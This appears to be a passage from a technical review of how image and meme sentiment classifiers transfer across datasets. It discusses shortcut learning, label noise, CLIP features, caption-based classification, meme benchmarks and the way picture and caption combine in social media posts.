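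Panda and colleagues ran a better test on three hand-labelled collections. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on each one and merged the emotions into positive and negative for testing. The last row gives the score for always choosing the larger class. The FI score in that row comes from *On the use of Vision-Language models for Visual Sentiment Analysis* (Bustos, Civit and colleagues, 2023).

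| Trained on | Twitter set (%) | FI (%) | Emotion-6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter set | 78.7 | 68.4 | 49.8 |
| FI | 61.4 | 84.8 | 69.2 |
| Emotion-6 | 54.3 | 64.3 | 77.7 |
| WEBEmo | 68.5 | 71.4 | 78.4 |
| Always the larger class | 61 | 70 | 61 |

The transfer loss between the three hand-labelled collections averages 19 points. In four of the six transfers, the model does worse than a program that always gives the same answer. Label shift explains some of the loss, because most pictures in FI and the Twitter set are positive and most in Emotion-6 are negative. WEBEmo was the best training source even though nobody had checked its labels. When tested on Emotion-6, the model trained on WEBEmo slightly beat the one trained on Emotion-6. The results on the Twitter pictures are imprecise because Panda and colleagues kept only about 127 of them for testing.

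Newer networks transfer better when the labels are good. Blanchini, Dimitri and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Sentiment Analysis via Semiotic Isotopy-Guided Dataset Construction*, trained CLIP-based classifiers on seven collections and tested each one on all seven. The paper is inconsistent about which collection in a pair was used for training, so the table gives both results for each pair without marking which is which.

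| Pair of collections | Accuracy in the two directions (%) |
|---|---|
| EmoSet and FI | 86.0 and 86.3 |
| EmoSet and Flickr | 81.6 and 84.5 |
| EmoSet and Instagram | 72.3 and 88.1 |
| EmoSet and T4SA | 61.2 and 79.4 |
| EmoSet and SentiBank | 65.7 and 65.8 |
| Flickr and Instagram | 69.0 and 74.4 |
| Flickr and T4SA | 25.1 and 43.5 |
| Instagram and T4SA | 25.5 and 39.3 |

Classifiers trained and tested on the same collection scored 96% on EmoSet and 92% on FI, so transferring between the two lowers accuracy by about 10 points in one direction and 6 in the other. Accuracy is mostly much lower for pairs that include SentiBank or T4SA, whose labels come from search phrases or text. The last three rows apparently include neutral pictures, which makes them harder, but 25% is still below the 33% expected from guessing among three classes.

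The loss is larger when a classifier has to name the emotion. In *EmoVerse*, Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-50 on either FI or EmoSet, using all eight emotions, and tested it on the other. Accuracy was about 48% in both directions, which is about 18 points lower than training and testing on FI, and 25 points lower than training and testing on EmoSet. Training on the EmoVerse collection gave 82% on EmoSet, but the collection contains EmoSet pictures, so that figure doesn't measure transfer.

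### Objects that stand in for feelings

Panda and colleagues showed a network trained on the FI image collection a photograph of an abandoned amusement park in New Orleans, closed since Hurricane Katrina. Nine out of ten students in their laboratory called the picture sad, but the network labelled it "amusement" with 99.9% confidence. FI's amusement class has many photographs of amusement parks, and the collection has no sad ones, so the network had learned to recognise the type of place rather than the emotion.

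To find out how common such shortcuts are, they used existing recognition software to list the objects in each picture. For an object $c$, they then computed the entropy of the emotion label:

$$H(Y\mid c)=-\sum_{y}p(y\mid c)\log p(y\mid c)$$

Here $y$ is either "sad" or "not sad". The entropy is zero if every picture of a balloon has the same label, and highest if half of them are sad. In FI, about 30% of the objects had zero entropy for sadness, and about 55% of the scene types had zero entropy for anger. Some of these zeros are probably due to chance, because an object that appears in only a few pictures can easily have the same label in all of them.

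In a second test, the researchers measured the consequences by training a detector to separate FI's sad pictures from its other pictures. It was right 82% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 61% when the non-sad pictures came from other collections. A detector trained on WEBEmo stayed at about 90%, presumably because WEBEmo's pictures are more varied.

Relying on objects to predict sentiment probably harms image classifiers more than relying on film words harms text classifiers. Tweets seldom contain words such as "screenplay", but parks, dogs and cars often appear in photographs, so a misleading association with one of them affects many predictions.

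Context can also reverse the meaning of an object. *From Pixels to Sentiment* (Campos, Jou and Giró-i-Nieto, 2016) divided pictures into overlapping patches to see which parts its network treated as positive or negative. The network seemed unable to tell a campfire from a burning building. It relied mainly on the principal object, even when the surroundings determined how a viewer would react to the scene.

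### Disagreement among viewers

All five workers agreed on 882 of the 1,269 pictures in the Twitter set, and they split three to two on 153. On average, a worker's label matched the majority 91% of the time, which is roughly the highest accuracy a classifier could be expected to reach. This figure slightly overstates the workers' agreement, because each worker's own vote counts towards the majority.

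People agree much less when the labels are finer. *Multimodal LLMs see sentiment* (da Silva, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) uses PerceptSent, a collection of 5,000 pictures, mostly of outdoor scenes. Five workers graded each picture on a five-point scale, and all five chose the same grade for only 446 pictures. When the grades were merged into positive, neutral and negative, all five agreed on 1,680, about a third.

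Many studies report results only for pictures that every labeller rated the same way, which makes classifiers look more accurate. The network that Campos and colleagues fine-tuned scored 83.0% on those pictures in the Twitter set and 74.9% on the whole set. Someone analysing real posts can't remove the ambiguous ones beforehand, so the lower figure is more useful. Even that figure doesn't account for neutral pictures, because the workers who labelled the set had to choose between positive and negative.

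Some apparent errors are reasonable readings of the picture. Bustos and colleagues describe a photograph of a child sledding that is labelled "cheerfulness". One of their classifiers predicted that label, while another predicted "sadness", perhaps because the landscape is grey and empty. The researchers suggest giving each picture several acceptable labels. Until datasets include these, part of the measured drop in performance across datasets will reflect differences between groups of annotators.

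### Snapshots, screenshots and filters

According to You and colleagues, people on Flickr tend to take more care over their photographs, while most pictures on Twitter are casual snapshots. Panda and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify which of three collections a picture came from, and it was right 64% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. FI leaned towards outdoor scenes, and Emotion-6 towards single objects on a plain background.

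Many pictures in posts aren't photographs. Vadicamo and colleagues found many screenshots and memes among the pictures from negative tweets, and had trouble finding negative tweets with natural photographs in a random sample. A network trained on ordinary photographs hasn't learned what a screenshot of an angry message means. A network trained on T4SA could have the opposite problem if it learns to treat pictures full of text as negative.

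Filters change the colours of a photograph and may mislead a classifier that relies on them, but none of these studies measured the effect. Colour alone is a weak guide to sentiment. Two classifiers were trained only on the colours of other pictures from the Twitter set, then tested on the unanimous Twitter pictures. The one given each picture's overall mix of colours scored 68%, and the one given the mix for each of 16 regions scored 71%, while always answering "positive" would have scored 66%. Filters therefore probably explain less of the loss than objects do, at least for networks that can recognise objects.

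### Fine-tuning on pictures from tweets

Researchers have tried several remedies on the Twitter set, so these remedies are easier to compare. In the table, "labels from tweets" means hand labels for pictures in the Twitter set, and the last column covers every picture in the set.

| Method | Study | Labels from tweets | Unanimous pictures (%) | All pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | – | No | 65.9 | 60.6 |
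| Network trained on SentiBank | You and colleagues | No | 72.2 | 66.7 |
| The same, after removing uncertain pictures | You and colleagues | No | 74.7 | 68.7 |
| VGG-19 trained on T4SA | Vadicamo and colleagues | No | 78.5 | 72.5 |
| Network trained on SentiBank, then fine-tuned | You and colleagues | Yes | 78.3 | 71.5 |
| VGG-19, fine-tuned directly | Vadicamo and colleagues | Yes | 88.1 | 80.0 |
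| VGG-19 trained on T4SA, then fine-tuned | Vadicamo and colleagues | Yes | 89.6 | 82.0 |
| Image descriptions and a text classifier | da Silva and colleagues | No | 95.6 | 88.0 |

The researchers fine-tuned the models on four fifths of the pictures at a time and tested them on the rest. You et al. gained about 6 points with about 700 labels on the pictures whose labelers all agreed, and about 5 points with about 1,000 labels on the whole set.

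The choice of network made a bigger difference. VGG-19 is a deeper network pre-trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. Fine-tuned on the same few hundred tweet pictures, it scored about 10 points higher than the network from You and colleagues. Object recognition can cause errors, but it also seems to be a necessary first step.

Training on sentiment data beforehand added little. Campos and colleagues fine-tuned one network design from several starting points and tested it on the unanimously labelled pictures. The network scored 83.0% after training on ImageNet, 80.6% after further training on SentiBank, and 84.4% after additional training on the English part of a multilingual successor to SentiBank. These differences are about as large as the variation between the five test portions. Starting from the Chinese part gave 80.6%. The researchers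 suggest this may reflect cultural differences, since all the crowd workers lived in the United States, but the 4-point gap between the Chinese and English parts is weak evidence for that.

### Cleaner labels and training in stages

You and colleagues also tried to remove unreliable SentiBank pictures without checking any by hand. After the first round of training, they ran the network on its own training pictures. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the probabilities it gave to positive and negative, they deleted the picture with probability

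$$p=\max\left(0,\;2-e^{|s_1-s_2|}\right)$$

A picture with a 50–50 prediction is always deleted, one at 80–20 has an 18% chance of being deleted, and one at 85–15 or higher is almost never deleted. The procedure removed about 8% of the pictures, and the network then trained further on the rest. Accuracy on the Twitter set rose by 2 to 2.5 points, but the advantage largely disappeared once both versions of the network had been fine-tuned on pictures from tweets.

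The formula removes pictures that the network classifies with low confidence. Because it doesn't use the pictures' labels, a mislabeled picture that the network classifies confidently stays in the training data. That may be why the gain was small.

Panda and colleagues trained a network on WEBEmo in three stages, from easy distinctions to hard ones. It first learned to separate positive from negative pictures, then to distinguish six emotions, and finally all 25. Mislabelling is probably less common at the first stage, since a picture of contentment returned by a search for "cheerfulness" is still correctly labelled positive. With staged training, the network's two-class accuracy averaged 72.8% on the three other collections, compared with 68.1% when it learned all 25 emotions at once and 70.4% when it learned the three levels together.

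A more recent method uses agreement between models to choose labels. Blanchini and colleagues trained one classifier on each of three collections (Flickr, Instagram and VippSent, which they had built earlier) and ran all three on two million web images. They kept the roughly 400,000 images that all three labeled the same way and trained a new classifier on them. The aim was to filter out labels based on accidental patterns in one collection. For example, if chairs appear only in the positive pictures of one collection, a model trained on it may label every picture of a chair positive, but the other two models are unlikely to make the same mistake.

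In all eight tests on other collections, the new classifier beat one trained on the three original collections combined, by 3 to 8 points and 5.5 on average. It beat the best of the three separate classifiers by 0.2 to 7.5 points. The largest improvement was on neutral pictures, where accuracy rose from 56% to 71% on one collection from psychological research and from 65% to 81% on another.

More images don't explain the whole gain, because requiring only two of the three models to agree produced 600,000 images but lower accuracy. The classifier's 96% score on its own test data means little, because the same agreement procedure labeled those images and removed the difficult ones. None of the eight other test collections comes from Twitter.

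### Labels from the text of tweets

Vadicamo and colleagues tested the label-supplying route, which uses a text classifier only during training. They collected about 3.4 million English tweets with pictures. Their text classifier combined an LSTM with word lists and grammatical features, and was trained on tweets, which gave it an advantage over a movie-review model. They kept the tweets it classified most confidently, but had to lower the threshold for negative tweets because there were so few. They then fine-tuned VGG-19 on about 376,000 of the pictures, divided equally among the three sentiment classes.

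The network reached 78.5% accuracy on the Twitter pictures that annotators labelled unanimously, without training on any hand-labelled images from tweets. This is 4 points better than the best result from SentiBank labels, but some of the lead comes from using VGG-19, since an older network design trained on the same pictures scored 76.6%. The fine-tuned results better isolate the value of the text-derived labels. Training on T4SA before fine-tuning raised VGG-19's accuracy by 1.5 points on the unanimous pictures and by 2 points on the whole set.

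The text classifier made many mistakes. Its F1 was 0.66 on a standard set of tweets, and about 0.71 at the confidence threshold that the researchers chose. Random mistakes matter less than one might expect. In a simplified case with two classes, let $p$ be the probability that a picture of a certain kind is positive, and $e$ the probability that the text classifier reverses its label. The share of such pictures with a positive label is then

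$$q=(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p)$$

If 90% of beach pictures are positive and 30% of labels are wrong, 66% of the beach pictures still have a positive label, so the network learns that beach pictures are usually positive. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, a scene whose pictures are mostly positive will also have mostly positive labels. Habitual sarcasm about one kind of scene can make most of its labels wrong, and more data won't correct this.

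Wrong labels also make the image network look worse than it is. On held-out T4SA pictures, it matched the text-derived label, one of three classes, only 51% of the time. If 30% of those labels were wrong, even a perfect network would match only 70%. Vadicamo and colleagues looked at the network's most confident predictions that differed from the text-derived labels and found several that fitted the picture better.

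The researchers used only one text classifier, so their results don't show how much accuracy would drop with a weaker one, such as a movie-review model. Many movie-review models also lack a neutral class. The researchers found that class particularly useful for web images because so many show simple objects or things for sale.

### Making one collection look like another

Alignment methods such as gradient reversal, which makes a text's domain hard to detect from the features the classifier uses, can also be applied to pictures. Image translation changes the pictures themselves. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Emotional Semantics-Preserved and Feature-Aligned CycleGAN for Visual Emotion Adaptation*, used it to adapt a classifier from FI to ArtPhoto, a collection of artistic photographs. A generator network, $G_{ST}$, redraws each FI picture in the style of ArtPhoto, while a discriminator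 learns to distinguish the redrawn pictures from real ArtPhoto ones. The classifier then trains on the redrawn pictures with their original labels.

Without further restrictions, the generator could turn every source picture into the same convincing art photograph. A second generator, $G_{TS}$, therefore translates in the opposite direction, and training penalises any difference after a round trip:

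$$\mathcal L_{\text{cycle}}=\lVert G_{TS}(G_{ST}(x_S))-x_S\rVert_1+\lVert G_{ST}(G_{TS}(x_T))-x_T\rVert_1$$

Translating an image into another style can change its sentiment, which makes its label wrong. A cheerful beach redrawn in dark colours, for example, may no longer be cheerful. The problem is less serious in object recognition, because a dog redrawn that way is still a dog. Zhao and colleagues add a loss that penalises differences between the emotions predicted before and after translation. They also add another discriminator to align the network's internal features.

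In eight-emotion classification, a ResNet trained on ArtPhoto scored 43.7% on that dataset, while one trained on FI scored 29.1% on it, a transfer loss of 14.6 points. Zhao and colleagues report an improvement of 11.4% over models trained only on the source. If that is a relative gain, it equals about 3 points, less than a quarter of the loss. If it is in percentage points, it equals more than three quarters. The target was artistic photography, so the result is weak evidence about snapshots and no evidence about screenshots, which have no natural equivalent in a photo collection.

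### Features from CLIP

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on millions of captioned pictures. Training moves each picture's vector towards its own caption's vector and away from those of other captions. People write captions about moods as well as objects, so the image vectors contain some information about sentiment before anyone adds sentiment labels.

CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing the picture's vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo that seems to express contentment" and choosing the closest. Bustos and colleagues tested this method and a classifier with only two small trained layers on top of the fixed image encoder. The table compares both with the ResNet-50 from Panda and colleagues. The trained models all used WEBEmo, and the scores are for two classes.

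| Model | WEBEmo (%) | FI (%) | Emotion-6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained in stages on WEBEmo | 81.4 | 71.4 | 78.4 |
| CLIP without sentiment training | 72.5 | 84.5 | 78.5 |
| CLIP features with two layers trained on WEBEmo | 80.0 | 83.1 | 84.6 |

The two trained models are almost equally accurate on WEBEmo, but the model with CLIP features is nearly 12 points better on FI. Accuracy on the source collection was therefore a poor guide to transfer, as it often is with text. CLIP without any sentiment training did about as well on FI as the ResNet-50 that Panda and colleagues had trained on FI (84.8%). This may be because FI contains natural scenes like those in CLIP's training data, while WEBEmo has many posed people and symbols. Some of FI's pictures may also have been in CLIP's training data, since they had been on the web for years.

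Better features also raise the in-domain accuracy against which transfer is compared. Blanchini and colleagues reached 92.4% on FI with CLIP features trained on FI, so transferring from WEBEmo still loses about 9 points. A good encoder therefore removes much of the loss, but labelling target pictures can still improve accuracy.

Training a classifier too long on its source dataset can reduce its accuracy on other collections. The classifiers were most accurate on WEBEmo after five or six passes through it, but they usually did best on other collections after one or two. Someone with a small labelled sample of posts could use it to decide when to stop training.

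### Passing a description to a text classifier

Da Silva and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to describe each PerceptSent image in detail. They then trained ModernBERT, a recent encoder, to classify the descriptions, and measured its F-scores with three classes.

| Method | At least three workers agree | All five agree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini labels the picture itself | 61.2 | 87.7 |
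| Description, ModernBERT with only the final layer trained | 66.6 | 90.6 |
| Description, ModernBERT fully fine-tuned | 77.5 | 95.8 |

Fine-tuning on labelled descriptions added 11 points on the less selective set. The quality of the descriptions also mattered, as the fine-tuned F-score was 69.8 instead of 77.5 when they came from MiniGPT-4, an open model. A newer model would not necessarily do better, since *MultiEmo-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-4o may do no worse than GPT-5.1 at analysing emotion in images.

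The researchers next applied a two-class version of this system to the Twitter set, without training on any of its pictures. It scored 95.6% on the unanimous pictures and 88.0% on all of them. The paper reports a gain of more than 8% over the best earlier system trained on the Twitter set, but that figure is relative and leaves out the stronger results from Vadicamo and colleagues. The gain over those results is 6 percentage points, which is still remarkable for a classifier that used no labels from the Twitter set. However, the set has been public since 2015, so its pictures may have been in GPT-4o mini's training data.

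Descriptions probably transfer well because they leave out much of what distinguishes one photo collection from another, such as sharpness, framing and colour balance. They also contain more opinion than a plain list of objects. GPT-4o mini called one scene "tranquil and inviting" and another "somber and tense", and a text classifier can use such words to infer sentiment. Short descriptions without such judgements are less useful. When Bustos and colleagues trained their CLIP-based classifier on brief descriptions alone, it scored 64% on WEBEmo, 8 points less than CLIP scored without any extra training.

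The same dependence on wording causes errors. For a photograph of a street with a pile of rubbish, the models described parked cars and a calm atmosphere but not the rubbish, and every fine-tuned classifier missed the negative label. The description of a steam train included "thick white steam" billowing from the smokestack, and the system labelled the picture negative, although it probably showed a tourist attraction.

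None of these experiments applied a movie-review model to the descriptions. The nearest test used VADER, a list of words with fixed sentiment scores that needs no training on pictures. Da Silva and colleagues found that VADER, applied to GPT-written descriptions with three sentiment classes, was about as accurate as two image networks trained on PerceptSent, and slightly more accurate when all five workers agreed. A movie-review model might do comparably well, because words such as "tranquil" and "somber" also appear in reviews, but it would probably misread words such as "dark" that reviewers often use as praise.

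## What happens with memes and with posts that pair a picture and a caption?

Memes are especially hard for sentiment classifiers. In three public competitions, the best systems scored little better than programs that guess at random or give the same answer every time. In posts that pair a picture with a caption, the picture and the text have different labels about half the time, and a movie-review model's wrong label for the caption can override an image model's correct one. Direct tests of sentiment transfer are scarce, so some of the evidence comes from hate detection.

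### The Memotion competitions

Memotion is a series of three meme datasets, each released with a competition. For the first, described in *SemEval-2020 Task 8*, Sharma, Bhageria and colleagues (2020) downloaded memes on 52 popular subjects, such as Trump and the Minions. They kept English memes with a clear picture and words printed on it. Crowd workers graded each meme from very negative to very positive, and the organizers merged the grades into three classes for the competition. The workers also rated how funny, sarcastic, offensive and motivational each meme was.

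For *Memotion 2*, Ramamoorthy, Gunti and colleagues (2022) collected memes from sites such as Reddit and Instagram and asked three workers what sentiment each meme's creator had intended. The third Memotion dataset mixes Hindi and English (Mishra, Suryavardan and colleagues, 2023, *Overview of Memotion 3*).

| Year | Memes | Measure | Organisers' baseline | Best system | Simple guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
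| 2020 | 9,871 | Macro F1 | 0.218 | 0.355 | 0.333 |
| 2022 | 10,000 | Weighted F1 | 0.434 | 0.532 | 0.509 |
| 2023 | 10,000 | Weighted F1 | 0.333 | 0.344 | At least 0.333 |

Weighted F1 counts each class in proportion to its size, so the 2020 scores aren't comparable with the later ones. The last column is a calculation rather than a competition result. For 2020 and 2023, it assumes a program that picks labels at random in their true proportions. The program's precision, recall and F1 for each class all equal that class's share of the data. The three shares add up to one, so their average is always 0.333, and the weighted average can't be lower.

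*BLUE at Memotion 2.0 2022* (Bucur, Cosma and Iordache, 2022) reports that 971 of the 1,500 test memes in the 2022 dataset were neutral, so a program that always answers "neutral" gets a weighted F1 of 0.509. Only two of the eight teams did better, and a third got the same score. The class proportions also changed between the training and test data, with positive memes falling from 22% to 5% and negative ones rising from 14% to 30%.

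The labels are probably part of the problem. In the 2020 data, about two thirds of the memes labelled positive were also labelled at least slightly offensive. "Positive" there often seems to mean a meme amused people, whereas in a movie review it means the writer approved of something. This difference in meaning is a case of concept shift. *The Hateful Memes Challenge Next Move* (2022) reports that another team judged the 2020 labels poor and chose only 328 of the memes to reuse for hate detection.

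Sharma, Kandasamy and Vasantha (2020) report in *Memebusters at SemEval-2020 Task 8* that their model had a macro F1 of 0.758 on the development memes but 0.325 on the test memes. They suggest that it confused neutral memes with positive ones. That confusion should have lowered both scores, though, so some of the development memes may also have been in the training data.

### Templates, overlaid text and borrowed meanings

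Many memes reuse a template, a well-known picture to which people add their own words. The Bad Luck Brian template is a school portrait of a smiling teenager. A model trained on photographs would probably classify it as positive, but people use it for stories of misfortune. That meaning comes from years of use rather than from anything in the picture. New templates also appear suddenly, so a template's meaning can be newer than a model's training data.

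Other memes use a picture as a metaphor. *Large Vision-Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Data Annotation of Memes* (Deng, Belongie and Christensen, 2025) gives the example of brightly coloured rubbish bins under a line about a terrible team with cool "skins", the costumes of video-game characters. The meme compares bad teammates to bins, but an accurate image description would mention only the coloured bins, and a movie-review model given the words would detect only one negative adjective and one positive one.

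The software that reads overlaid text also makes mistakes. The Memotion organisers had crowd workers correct them in the first dataset and checked the text by hand in the second. A classifier applied to new memes would have to use the uncorrected text, so it would probably score lower.

Deng and colleagues cite an earlier study of seven popular meme datasets, which found that 50.4% of the items were unrelated to memes. A classifier's score on such a dataset therefore partly measures how well it handles ordinary pictures and screenshots.

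### From constructed memes to memes on the web

The clearest test of moving a model from one collection of memes to another concerns hate rather than sentiment. It uses the Hateful Memes dataset, which *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) introduced. Facebook's researchers constructed its 10,000 memes by pairing texts with pictures. Many hateful memes have a harmless twin with the same words and a different picture, or the same picture and different words, so a model that uses only the words or only the picture can't tell all of these pairs apart. The dataset also supplies the text of each meme, so models don't have to read it from the image.

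Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Memes in the Wild*, took models trained on this dataset and tested them on memes from Pinterest. They labelled those memes by search term, counting results for "sexist memes" as hateful and results for "wholesome memes" as harmless. The table gives F1 for the hateful class.

| Model | Facebook memes, text supplied | Facebook memes, text read by software | Pinterest memes, text read by software |
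|---|---|---|---|
| Text only (BERT) | 0.408 | 0.320 | 0.327 |
| Picture only | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.351 |
| Text and picture, Concat BERT | 0.321 | 0.278 | 0.184 |
| Text and picture, MMBT-Grid | 0.396 | 0.328 | 0.351 |
| Text and picture, Late Fusion | 0.499 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| CLIP without training on hate | 0.509 | 0.509 | 0.543 |
| CLIP features with a trained final layer | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.569 |

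Late Fusion, the best of the three models that combine text and picture models, lost 0.028 when software read the words from the memes and another 0.094 on the Pinterest memes. The text-only model lost 0.088 from this step and nothing more on Pinterest. Errors in extracting the text can therefore hurt a model as much as switching to a new collection of memes. The software settings that worked best on Pinterest memes produced text with a similarity of 0.67 to the correct words there, but only 0.32 on Facebook memes.

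The Pinterest memes were also more varied: about 15% were plain text and 7% were screenshots, while the Facebook set contained only pictures with words on them. CLIP did slightly better on Pinterest, which Kirk and colleagues attribute to its training on about 400 million pictures and texts from the internet. CLIP also takes the whole image as input, so it doesn't depend on the text-reading software.

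These scores are low. Since 37% of the sampled memes counted as hateful, labeling every meme hateful would give an F1 of 0.54, and only the trained CLIP model clearly beat that on Pinterest. The search-term labels must contain mistakes, and nobody trained a model on Pinterest memes for comparison, so the drops in score don't measure transfer loss. They are better evidence that prepared text makes a benchmark too easy than of how much accuracy a sentiment model would lose. Testing within a single collection is still common. *MemeTAG* (2026), for example, trains and tests its classifier separately on each of three meme datasets, including Facebook's.

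### Training on labelled text or photographs first

Studies that train a sentiment model on memes and test it on ordinary posts are hard to find. A few studies instead use ordinary text or pictures to improve a meme classifier. The most careful is *Unimodal Intermediate Training for Multimodal Meme Sentiment Classification* (Hazman, McKeever and Griffith, 2023). Its classifier uses a small network to combine the outputs of CLIP's image and text encoders.

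Hazman and colleagues trained their classifier in three ways and ran each version ten times. The baseline learned only from the 7,000 Memotion 2 training memes. The second version trained first on 7,799 labelled photographs, with an empty text as its other input, and then on the memes. The third trained first on 16,399 review sentences from DynaSent, with a black image in place of the picture, and then on the memes. This third version is a rare test of whether reviews help with memes.

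| Training | Average weighted F1 | p-value against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Memes only | 0.5119 | – |
| Photographs, then memes | 0.5145 | 0.193 |
| Text, then memes | 0.5178 | 0.027 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the extra training had no effect. By the usual 0.05 threshold, the labelled text brought a significant gain and the photographs did not.

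With only 60% of the labelled memes, the text-first version averaged 0.5245, more than the baseline reached with all of them. Hazman and colleagues conclude that labelled text can replace 40% of the labelled memes.

They think the photographs helped little because pictures in memes work differently. Almost anyone finds a photograph of a quiet beach pleasant, but the smiling boy in Bad Luck Brian stands for misfortune only to people who know the template. They suggest that the gain from text came from memes with longer texts or a revealing structure, such as a contrast between what people think something is like and what it is really like, but add that their results don't establish why the text helped.

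The extra data contained about twice as many sentences as photographs. The sentences were spread fairly evenly over the three classes, while 68% of the photographs were positive. A larger and better-balanced photograph collection might have helped more.

The gain from text is only 0.006, and even the text-first version is just 0.009 above a program that always answers "neutral". This result also narrowly misses the p-value threshold of 0.025 that researchers often use when they make two comparisons.

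The 40% saving in labelled memes is uncertain too. When Hazman and colleagues reduced the number of memes, they also made the classes more balanced, which may be why the text-first version scored higher with 60% of the memes than with all of them. When both versions trained on the same reduced sets, starting with text helped significantly between 50% and 80% of the memes, but not over the whole range from 5% to 80%. Extra text should be most useful when labelled memes are scarcest, so the lack of a clear benefit with the smallest sets is a reason for caution.

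Earlier attempts had mixed results. Hazman and colleagues describe one that first trained its encoders on tweets with pictures and captions, which helped on some meme tasks but not others. In another, adding 1,000 ordinary Flickr photographs to a set of Tamil memes made a trolling detector less accurate.

### How often picture and caption disagree

Research on ordinary posts often uses MVSA, a collection of tweets with pictures that Niu's group released in 2016. The smaller part, MVSA-Single, has 5,129 text-picture pairs. One annotator gave each pair two labels, one for the text and one for the picture. Nobody labelled the post as a whole, so researchers derive an overall label using a rule that *A Deep Multi-Level Attentive network for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2020) sets out. If the two labels match, the post gets that label. If one is neutral, the post gets the other. If one is positive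 and the other negative, researchers discard the post.

The rule leaves 4,511 pairs. *Leveraging Textual-Cues for Enhancing Multimodal Sentiment Analysis by Object Recognition* (2026) uses a stricter version that keeps only matching pairs, leaving 2,486. The other 2,025 pairs kept by the first rule therefore don't match.

| Labels of picture and text | Pairs | Share (%) | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
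| The same | 2,486 | 48 | Keep the label |
| One neutral, the other positive or negative | 2,025 | 39 | Use the label that isn't neutral |
| One positive, the other negative | 618 | 12 | Discard the post |

Picture and text disagree in about half of these posts, but they contradict each other in only about one in eight. The share of contradictions depends on the starting total. *A Fair and Comprehensive Comparison of Multimodal Tweet Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2021) gives that total as 4,869 pairs, which would reduce the share to about 7%.

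Even a perfect text model would often be wrong about the whole post. In each of the 2,025 pairs with one neutral label, the derived label matches either the text or the picture, but not both. The accuracies of a perfect text model and a perfect image model would therefore average 78% on the 4,511 pairs. Any mistakes a movie-review model makes on the captions would add to these errors.

The rule also makes the benchmark easier than real posts because it removes the contradictory pairs, which probably include much of the sarcasm. If a system were right on 80% of the remaining pairs and half of the discarded ones, its accuracy on all the posts would be 76%. The rule also leaves few neutral posts, since both labels have to be neutral. Only 470 of the 4,511 pairs are neutral, or about 10%, far below the share of neutral tweets in SemEval. Recent papers such as *TI-JEPA* (2025) and *An Enhanced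 Dual Transformer Contrastive Network for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2025) still use the rule.

### Sarcasm that needs the picture

One Instagram user complained of "rubbish weather" in Liverpool under a photograph of a beautiful day. A text model would call the post negative, although the writer meant the opposite. Schifanella, de Juan and colleagues (2016) give this example in *Detecting Sarcasm in Multimodal Social Platforms*, where they measured how often people need the picture to recognise sarcasm.

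They took 1,000 posts each from Instagram and Tumblr that their writers had tagged as sarcastic, and removed the tags. Five crowd workers saw only the text of each post and decided whether it was sarcastic. If most of them didn't think it was, five workers judged the post again with its picture.

| Majority judgement | Instagram (%) | Tumblr (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic from the text alone | 37.8 | 23.6 |
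| Sarcastic only with the picture | 37.4 | 44.5 |
| Not sarcastic | 24.8 | 31.9 |

So readers needed the picture for roughly four in ten of these posts. The figure applies only to posts that their writers tagged as sarcastic, so it doesn't show how common the problem is among all posts. These writers may also have relied on the tag to make their meaning clear, which would leave the text more ambiguous than usual. The researchers tried to filter out memes, so the result concerns ordinary pictures.

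Schifanella and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect sarcasm. On the Instagram posts whose sarcasm readers had missed without the picture, mixed with an equal number of other posts, a model using words and word pairs was 81.7% accurate. Adding the objects and scenes that software recognised in the picture raised this to 86.6%. On Tumblr the gain was only 0.2 points. The words alone worked surprisingly well, given that readers had needed the picture. The model may have learned which topics and hashtags tend to accompany a sarcasm tag.

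### Combining the two models

The simplest way to use both parts of a post is to classify each separately and average the scores. If $w$ is the weight on the text, the combined probability of "positive" is

$$p=w\,p_{\text{text}}+(1-w)\,p_{\text{image}}$$

A post that pairs a photograph of a collapsed tent in a muddy field with the caption "living the dream" is negative as a whole. Suppose a movie-review model classifies the caption by its literal meaning and gives "positive" a probability of 0.98, while an image model gives it 0.20. With equal weights the average is 0.59, so the combined label is positive. This label is wrong because the text model was more confident than the image model, which had classified the post correctly.

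One quick correction is to lower the text's weight, $w$. Any $w$ below about 0.38 changes the classification to negative, and $w$ = 0.3 gives a combined probability of 0.43. Another is to correct the text model's overconfidence before averaging. Temperature scaling with $T$ = 4 lowers its probability from 0.98 to 0.73, and the equal-weight average falls to 0.46. Choosing $w$ or $T$ requires some labelled posts.

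Both corrections can also cause errors. Another post might pair a photograph of runners covered in mud after a race with the caption "we did it". The post is positive, but the two models might well give it the same scores, 0.98 and 0.20. Lowering the weight on the text would then mislabel this post as negative. No rule that uses only the two scores can label both posts correctly, because the scores are identical.

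Joint training avoids this by giving one classifier the features of both the caption and the picture, and training it on labelled pairs. Suppose the classifier learns a weight of +1 for "living the dream", +3 for "we did it" and −2 for a muddy scene, and adds up the weights that apply.

| Post | Sum of weights | Probability of "positive" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "living the dream", muddy tent | −1 | 27% | Negative |
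| "we did it", muddy runners | +1 | 73% | Positive |
| "living the dream", beach | +1 | 73% | Positive |

All three labels are now right. The classifier gives "living the dream" a smaller weight than a review model would, because its training data included posts in which the phrase was sarcastic. The MVSA rule discards such posts, so a classifier trained on MVSA would have little chance to learn this.

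A model that only adds weights for words and pictures still can't reliably detect a conflict between them. Suppose a weather post is sarcastic when its caption praises a picture of rain or complains about a picture of sunshine, and sincere when it praises sunshine or complains about rain. Together, the two sarcastic posts contain the same words and pictures as the two sincere ones, so each pair's scores add up to the same total whatever the weights. The sarcastic posts therefore can't both score higher than both sincere ones. Detecting the conflict requires a network that can respond to particular combinations of words and pictures. The best model from Schifanella and colleagues only adds weights, so its gain on Instagram probably came from the subjects of the pictures rather than from detecting contradictions.

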